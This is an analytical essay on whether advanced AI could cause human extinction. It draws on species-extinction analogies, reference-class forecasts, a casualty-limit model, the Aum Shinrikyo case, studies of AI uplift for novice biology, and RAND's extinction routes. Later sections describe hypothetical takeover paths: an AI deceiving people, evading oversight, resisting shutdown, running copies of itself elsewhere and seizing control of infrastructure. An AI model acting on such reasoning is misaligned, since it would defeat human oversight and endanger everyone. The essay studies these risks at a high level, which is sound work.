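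Most of these successes were in small places. The median island cleared of rats covered about 10 hectares. *Reduced vertebrate diversity independent of spatial scale following feral swine invasions* cites an earlier count in which 78% of successful rodent eradications were on islands smaller than 100 hectares, and notes little success on a large scale. Large-scale removal is possible with enough persistence, however. *The large‐scale removal of mammalian invasive alien species in Northern Europe* counts 12 of 15 large programmes as successful, though some need continuing work to keep the animals out.

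The difficulty lies in how few survivors a campaign can afford. Suppose an island has 10,000 rats and each has a chance s of surviving the poison, independently of the others. The chance that none survives is

(1 − s)^10,000

To reach 88%, s must be about 1 in 78,000. Poison that killed 99.9% of the rats would leave ten alive on average, and ten rats can repopulate an island. Real rats do not survive independently. If the poison misses a corner of the island, all the rats there survive, so campaigns have to cover the whole island.

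An indifferent optimizer has no reason to make this effort, but it can still cause an extinction. It may destroy a species' whole habitat, as the builders of San Francisco destroyed that of the Xerces blue butterfly, or leave too few survivors to sustain the species, as hunters did with the passenger pigeon. Either would be harder to do to humans than to a butterfly or a colonial bird, because people live almost everywhere and can recover from small numbers.

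### The comparison with gorillas

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* contains the best-known version of the analogy between extinct or endangered species and people facing AI. People dominate other animals because of their brains, not their strength, so what happens to gorillas now depends more on people than on gorillas. A machine with greater general intelligence could hold the same power over people. The argument has four premises and a conclusion if we include the assumptions that others usually take for granted.

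1. People have power over other species because they are more intelligent.
2. People harm other species mainly by pursuing their own goals, without hostility.
3. AI could become much more intelligent than people.
4. An AI's goals would compete with people's needs for some of the same resources.
5. Therefore people's survival would depend on the AI's goals, as gorillas' survival depends on people's.

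The philosopher Joe Carlsmith objects to the first premise by pointing out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled what happened to them. Freitas-Groff quotes this objection in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* and knows of no species other than humans that has caused widespread extinctions through its intelligence. So greater intelligence is not sufficient, and people also needed language, cooperation and tools that improved over many generations. An AI trained on human writing would start with much of the knowledge those generations built up, which makes the objection weaker when applied to AI.

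The second premise is the best supported. The hunters, lighthouse keepers and builders had nothing against their victims. They had competing uses for the same birds or land, and that was enough. But cats and rats did much of the killing on islands, without being more intelligent than people. Freitas-Groff replies that disease, predation and over-harvesting are all cases of a species expanding without regard for its neighbours. This is fair for cleared habitat, but the closer parallel for introduced predators would be an AI that released something harmful by accident. Most island extinctions therefore provide little evidence about the effect of intelligence itself.

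The fourth premise depends on the AI's goal, and is most plausible when more of a shared resource would always further that goal, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem.

Even if all four premises are true, they show that people would depend on AI, not that they would die out. Gorillas are endangered but alive, partly because some people want them to be. Conservation has brought back other animals too. IUCN's *Arctic seals threatened by climate change, birds decline globally* (2025) credits it with the recovery of the green turtle, and Euronews' *‘Conservation works’* (2026) reports that the sei whale and the Arabian oryx have also recovered. The analogy offers this hope only if an AI places at least some value on people, which an indifferent optimizer by definition does not. Human concern for wildlife also came too late for many species. Of the 172,620 species on the Red List in October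 2025, 48,646 were at risk of extinction.

People also differ from most of the victims. They breed slowly, like many of the large mammals that died out, but more than 8 billion people live across every continent, whereas the typical extinct genus had one species on one island. People can also recognise a threat and organise against it. Most importantly, they build the AI and can try to shape its goals, whereas other animals had no such influence over humans. These are strong objections to treating human extinction as the expected result, but they are weaker if an AI can prevent people from organising, or if developers do not know how to give it the goals they intend.

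### From analogy to probability

Some forecasters start from a reference class, a set of past events similar to the one they want to predict, and use the frequency of an outcome in that class as a first estimate. Freitas-Groff used species extinctions, the comparison Grilo favoured, to calculate what this method would give as the probability of human extinction caused by artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI here means AI that surpasses people in general. The result depends almost entirely on which species are in the class.

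| What the class measures | Share lost |
|---|---|
| Genera of very large animals, after people arrived | 67% |
| Species of very large animals, after people arrived | 50% |
| Species of large and medium-sized mammals, after people arrived | 34% |
| All mammal species, projected over the next 100 years | 16% |
| Species of very large animals, averaged over the eight great apes | 6.3% |
| Island bird species, for each mammal predator introduced | 0.6% |
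| Species of very large animals, averaged over 450 primates | 0.1% |
| Island bird species, for each mammal herbivore introduced | 0% |

Averaging over apes or primates means treating humans as one intelligent species among several and assuming that the others caused no extinctions. Dividing by eight makes sense for someone who does not know whether AI would affect the world more like a human or more like an orangutan, but makes little sense for someone who already expects AI to be more capable than people. Wiens and Saban's count of all assessed species since 1500 would add another 0.6% to the list.

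Freitas-Groff also had to decide how fast an AI would act. People took thousands of years to eliminate the largest animals, so an AI working at that pace would cause practically no extinctions in fifty years. But an AI might do the equivalent of all that human thinking within the fifty years, and then the full percentages would apply. After weighting these possibilities, Freitas-Groff reports an average of 6.7% over fifty years. The geometric mean, which small estimates pull down further, is 0.5%. The class of other alleged extinction threats, such as asteroids and engineered diseases, averages 0.005%, less than a thousandth of the 6.7% average.

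Freitas-Groff combines all the classes, including product defects and earlier inventions, and estimates the chance of extinction by 2070 at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6, with averages from 0.03% to 4%. Freitas-Groff offers these as starting points to adjust, and leans slightly towards thinking the species figures are too low for AI, but acknowledges that they could be too high because people design AI.

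The share of species driven extinct gives a probability of extinction for humans only if humans resemble a species picked at random from the class. The data also contain less information than the thousands of species suggest, because the spread of one species, ours, caused nearly all of the losses among large animals. We therefore have close to one example of what a new and more capable kind of agent does to the others.

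The same exercise gives much higher numbers for the loss of resources. People use about half of the world's land, and monitored wildlife populations have shrunk by an average of 69% since 1970. Freitas-Groff's combined estimates of the share of humanity's present resources that AI would come to control range from 5% to 60%, with averages of 16% to 26%. On this evidence, a species that shares the planet with a more capable one usually survives, but with fewer members and less land. Many people could die in such an outcome without humanity becoming extinct, unlike in Dickens's everyone-or-no-one pattern.

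## Whether removing human limits removes the ceiling on casualties

An agent can be much more capable than its victims and still kill few of them, because something other than a lack of ability may stop it first. A war may end in a settlement, the police may break up a plot, or an attacker may decide that enough people have died. Greater capability helps an agent get past some of these limits, but not necessarily the one it reaches first.

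### The lowest limit

A simple model sets the death toll D at the lowest of four limits:

D = min(M, C, T, W)

The table starts with invented values for four limits on the number of deaths, then raises them one after another. M is the number the attacker wants, C is the number it has the skill and resources to cause, T is the number it reaches before it stops or somebody stops it, and W is the number that is physically possible.

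| Change, added to those above it | M | C | T | W | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10,000 | 100 | 100,000 | 1 billion | 100 |
| Capability rises a thousandfold | 10,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 1 billion | 10,000 |
| The attacker no longer holds back | none | 100,000 | 100,000 | 1 billion | 100,000 |
| Capability rises another thousandfold | none | 100 million | 100,000 | 1 billion | 100,000 |
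| Nobody can stop the attacker | none | 100 million | none | 1 billion | 100 million |
| Capability rises another thousandfold | none | 100 billion | none | 1 billion | 1 billion |

The first thousandfold rise in capability increases deaths only a hundredfold, from 100 to 10,000, because the attacker does not want to kill more people than that. A political group that gets help from AI would be in roughly this position. If the attacker had become willing to kill more people but gained no capability, the toll would have stayed at 100.

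The model may also explain why the distribution of war sizes hardly changed while armies went from muskets to missiles. If exhaustion or a settlement usually ended wars before either side reached the limit of its capacity to kill, raising that limit with better weapons would have had little effect on the size of most wars.

In reality, the limits affect one another. For example, a more capable attacker may be harder to stop, so a rise in C can also raise T. An indifferent optimizer isn't aiming for any number of deaths, so M is replaced by the number that its best plan for some other goal happens to cause, which may be zero.

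### Why the exponents of two limits add up

Attackers differ in what they want and in what they can do. Suppose the toll an attacker wants exceeds s with probability s^(−a), and the toll it can achieve exceeds s with probability s^(−b), where the smallest toll is one death. The actual toll exceeds s only if both limits do. If the two are independent, their probabilities multiply:

P(D > s) = s^(−a) × s^(−b) = s^(−(a + b))

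The tail exponents of the two limits therefore add together. The exponent of 1.4 measured for terrorist attacks could be the sum of 0.6 for one limit and 0.8 for the other. With both limits in place, an attack ten times as deadly as another is about 1/25 as likely. If AI removed the limit with the exponent of 0.8, the deadlier attack would be about 1/4 as likely. For an attack a thousand times as deadly, the ratio would rise from about 1/16,000 to about 1/63.

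These numbers are only an illustration. Each recorded attack reveals only the lower of its two limits, so the tolls can't show how the 1.4 divides between them. If the split were 1.3 and 0.1, removing the second limit would make little difference, because an attack ten times as deadly would be 1/20 as likely instead of 1/25.

The physical ceiling on deaths affects the average toll much more once a human limit is removed. At an exponent of 1.4, the average is about 3.5 deaths whether the ceiling is a million deaths or 8 billion. At 0.6, the average is about 630 deaths with the lower ceiling and 23,000 with the higher one.

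The exponents add only if motive and skill are unrelated. If the attackers who want the most deaths are always the most skilled, the combined exponent is the larger of a and b, not their sum. One limit alone would then need an exponent of 1.4 to match the record, and removing the other would leave the combined exponent unchanged.

Jenkins's remark that the most capable groups were also the most likely to make political calculations suggests the opposite relationship, in which more skilled attackers are more restrained. Large attacks are then rarer than the sum of the exponents implies. In the extreme case, where the most skilled attacker is always the most restrained, exponents of 0.6 and 0.8 would rule out any attack more than about 2.7 times as deadly as the smallest. Giving every attacker unlimited skill would then produce a heavy tail. Real attacks vary far too much in size for the relationship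 to be so strict, but the more closely skill and restraint are linked, the more AI assistance could change the tail.

### Aum Shinrikyo

The cult Aum Shinrikyo is the clearest example of an attacker that wanted to kill on a vast scale but lacked the skill. It had several thousand members, some with advanced training in chemistry and biology, and a US Senate inquiry put its assets at about a billion dollars. In *Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons efforts*, Bleek describes its biological programme as the most extensive known outside a state.

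The cult turned to violence after failing in elections and set up its first weapons laboratory in 1990, according to The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo’s legacy of toxic terror*. That year members sprayed a toxin from trucks near US military bases, the Imperial Palace and Japan's parliament. The spray was harmless and nobody noticed it. In 1993 they released anthrax over a neighbourhood. Some pets and birds died and residents complained of the smell, but no people were hurt.

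Aum's chemical attacks killed 22 people, very few for an organisation with so much money and about five years to prepare. Sarin killed eight people in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and 13 on the Tokyo subway on 20 March 1995, and another nerve agent killed one man. The Tokyo attack also injured more than 5,500 people, according to Zanders (1999), in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*.

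Aum Shinrikyo killed 22 people with chemical weapons and nobody with biological ones. The cult had the same aims and funds in both efforts, so motive cannot explain the difference. Danzig, Sageman and Leighton investigated how the cult developed its weapons in *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), partly by interviewing members, some of them on death row (NTI, *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*). Danzig's explanation is that a trained chemist can follow a recipe, whereas growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel" (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). Rosenau inferred in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* (2001) that killing large numbers of people with biological weapons is considerably harder than many had alleged.

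Both skill and time limited the cult. It rushed the Tokyo attack because it expected a police raid, so the police shortened its preparations even though they failed to prevent the attack. But Bleek concludes that repeated failures did not dissuade the cult, which suggests that it would have used better technical help if it had found any.

Analysts disagree about what Aum wanted. ÓhÉigeartaigh, in *Extinction of the human species*, writes that it wanted to kill everyone except its own members. The philosopher Thorstad (2023), in *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, denies that the cult sought to destroy humanity. On either account it wanted far more than 22 deaths, so lack of skill still explains the low toll. The disagreement matters more for estimating how many groups would kill everyone if they could, because on Thorstad's account Aum would not be one of them.

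### How much AI helps beginners

If lack of skill kept Aum's toll low, an AI that supplied the skill could raise the toll of the next such group. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI gives novices such skill in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to teach themselves a series of tasks resembling the work of producing a virus. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

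Only 4 of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it. But the AI group did better on some measures. 69% of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the others, and the share of people who reached a given step was higher in the AI group for 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

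AI made a larger difference to work done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that AI raised beginners' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that is an odds ratio, and accuracy rose by a factor of about 3.4.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined the AI group's laboratory notebooks for one task and found that many participants failed because of the materials and method they chose before starting the physical work. This suggests a different explanation from one reading of the two results, that AI supplies knowledge but not manual skill. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 of 60 people as requesting the right materials, but many of those had also requested wrong ones. Only 29 used a combination that could have worked, and 12 of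 them succeeded.

So 31 people had already gone wrong at a step that needed no manual skill, often on bad advice from the AI. The success rate for the physical step may have been as high as 41%, though some of the 31 might have failed at the bench anyway. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes, so a new trial might show a larger effect.

Other researchers doubt that inexperience was ever much protection. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) cites a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make a bomb. Under Danzig's distinction, that example is weak evidence about biology, because Aum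 also managed the chemistry.

The danger added by greater skill depends on who gains it. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) models a future AI that coaches people through the laboratory work and planning of an attack. It estimates that, without new safeguards, such an AI would increase the number of people able to engineer a virus 11-fold, from about 89,000 to 981,000. The yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would rise only about sevenfold, from 0.15% to about 1%.

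The chance rises less than the number of people able to make a virus because Righetti assumes that more skilled people are more likely to try. Among those able to make one, biology PhDs are assumed to try ten times as often as science graduates before AI and five times as often with it. Most of the newly capable people don't have a biology PhD. The range for the AI case is wide, from 0.15% to 13%, and the attempt rates are guesses about events that have almost never happened.

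Righetti's AI coach would enable another 10% of science graduates to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza. In the trial, mid-2025 models produced no such gain in the share of people who completed the core tasks. But the trial was small, and its range for that share extends up to 2.62 times the internet group's 6.6%, which would be a gain of almost 11 percentage points.

### Thorstad's doubts about extinction by disease

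Righetti's typical epidemic kills 2.5 million people, about 0.03% of humanity. Thorstad complains that writers on catastrophic risk move from dangers of this kind to extinction without justifying the step. His main target is the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the chance that an engineered pandemic permanently destroys humanity's prospects by 2100 at 1 in 30. Ord reasons that the more people gain access to biotechnology, the more likely it is that one of them wants to kill everybody. Thorstad replies that this argument is about motive and does not show that the technology will make killing everybody possible.

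The evidence on means supports Thorstad. The Soviet Union employed 9,000 scientists in more than a dozen secret laboratories, but an expert Thorstad quotes concluded that in 20 years the programme produced no weapon that would have changed the outcome of a battle. A thousand-page US government-commissioned study of risky virus research modelled nothing worse than 80 million deaths. Disease is the confirmed cause of only one known mammal extinction, that of a rat on Christmas Island. People also respond to epidemics, and measures such as restrictions on movement may have cut Covid-19 cases in Wuhan and the surrounding province 67-fold by the end of February 2020.

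These are good reasons to reject 1 in 30 as a finding, but they are weaker evidence about an optimizing adversary. Natural diseases do not aim at extinction, so their record is a sample of the base distribution. Soviet planners wanted a weapon that an army could use, and an army cannot use a disease that might come back to kill its own side. Readers of Thorstad's essay also objected that nobody can have evidence yet about what amateurs will be able to do in 2085. Thorstad could fairly answer that a lack of evidence does not support a high estimate either.

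### Limits of people and limits of the world

Some of the limits that held Aum back were human ones that an AI may not share. An AI can start with skills that take people years to acquire. For a large plot, it can use copies of itself instead of recruits who may reveal the plot, and the copies can divide the work, while a person can attend to only one thing at a time. An AI can also, in principle, wait for decades, whereas a human attacker grows old or goes to prison. At present, though, companies often replace their models within a year or two, so the AI would first need somewhere else to run.

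Other limits would remain no matter how intelligent the attacker was, such as the time it takes to build factories and process materials. Suppose an attack needs two years of planning and one year of production. An AI that plans a thousand times faster would finish the planning in less than a day, but production would still take a year, so the whole project would be only about three times as fast.

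ÓhÉigeartaigh points out that to cause extinction, an attack must reach almost everyone, wherever they live, and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce.

The AI also needs electricity, chips and repairs, which people now provide. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, November 2026) describes AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents plan DNA experiments and run the equipment. Automation reduced the expertise a user needs, but people still had to build the laboratory, prepare and restock its chemicals, and deal with some equipment failures.

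### RAND's three routes to extinction

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published by the RAND Corporation in 2025, examines the physical limits in more detail. Michael Vermeer, who led the project, described it in the article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. The three researchers asked whether an AI could succeed in killing everyone, not whether it would try. They started from the hypothesis that no scenario is conclusively an extinction threat, and tried to disprove it for nuclear war, disease and climate change.

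They found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Even if it launched all 12,000-plus warheads, people are too numerous and spread out for the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter to kill everyone.

They could not rule out extinction by disease. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually restore the population. If 4,000 are enough, an attacker has to kill all but one person in two million. A combination of pathogens could probably come close to 100% lethality, but some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to find and kill them too.

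Ordinary global warming would leave some places habitable, but mass-producing much more powerful greenhouse gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable. RAND considered this a true extinction threat. It was unclear, however, how AI would be instrumental, according to RAND's report as quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*.

RAND concluded that on all three routes, the AI would need to aim at extinction, gain control of key physical systems, persuade or deceive people for long enough, and keep running without human maintenance. The last requirement is hard to meet because the infrastructure AI relies on "would almost certainly shut down" once enough people had died.

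RAND is sceptical about extinction, but its results allow for many more deaths than that scepticism might suggest. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites one estimate that a nuclear war between Russia and the United States could kill more than 5 billion people, mainly through famine, although other modellers expect a much milder effect on the climate. The difference between 5 billion and 8 billion deaths decides whether humanity survives, but it is barely visible on a casualty curve that spans nine orders of magnitude.

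RAND also concluded that none of its scenarios could happen by accident. In the greenhouse gas scenario, part of the reason is that the producer would have to hide its activity from people. This reason is persuasive as long as people can still shut down the factories. An indifferent optimizer that already controlled industry would not need to hide, and it could change the atmosphere or the land as a by-product of other activity.

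### Building around the physical limits

In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on such risks, argues that RAND examined the wrong step. Conquerors rarely kill everyone in a territory they want to control. The Netherlands, with 9 million inhabitants, surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people. On the group's account, an AI would likewise need only to show enough strength to end resistance, and could then cause extinction by any method and over any length of time.

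This reply is strong because it changes which limits matter. An AI in control would not have to kill everyone before the survivors could hide, and slow production would no longer protect anybody. It could keep people working until it had machines to replace them. It might not need many robots at first, since it could hire people with stolen money or persuade them to help. Many robots may be built anyway, and RAND itself warned in a separate paper that millions of them could one day be "a software update away" from obeying a hostile AI.

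Rotterdam is an imperfect precedent, however. The German army had already overrun much of the country, and it governed afterwards with human soldiers and Dutch officials. People who surrender usually expect to live, so an AI would have to hide its plan to kill them later. Above all, the argument assumes the AI can win control. The International AI Safety Report of 2026 judged that current systems cannot, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). To do so, these systems would have to become much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown.

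The Observatory's argument therefore implies that the ceiling depends less on physics than on whether people stop the AI while it still needs them. Building power stations, chip factories and robots takes years and is hard to hide, but it looks much like ordinary economic growth. People might watch it happen, and even pay for it, without seeing a reason to intervene.

Even loss of control over AI need not lead to extinction. The failure-mode analysis that Sienicki and Sienicki published in October 2026 separates three outcomes: the death of every human, a collapse from which civilisation can never recover, and a permanent loss of human influence over the future. People could lose that influence and still be alive and prosperous. For outcomes that begin with a catastrophe, the analysis sets out a chain of steps, each of which needs its own evidence: hazardous use of AI, real-world effects,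 wide spread, failed intervention, catastrophe, failed recovery and a permanent outcome.

If each of the chain's six transitions had a 50% chance once the previous one had happened, the chance of completing the whole chain would be about 1.6%. Sienicki and Sienicki give no such probabilities and warn against a universal formula that multiplies risk factors, partly because barriers can share a weakness. For example, an AI able to defeat human intervention is probably also better than most at preventing recovery. If the first transition had a 50% chance and each of the other five had a 90% chance after it, the result would be about 30%. Two people can therefore agree on how hard the first transition is but differ almost twentyfold on the chance of reaching the last, if one expects the barriers to fail separately and the other expects one very capable AI to defeat them all.
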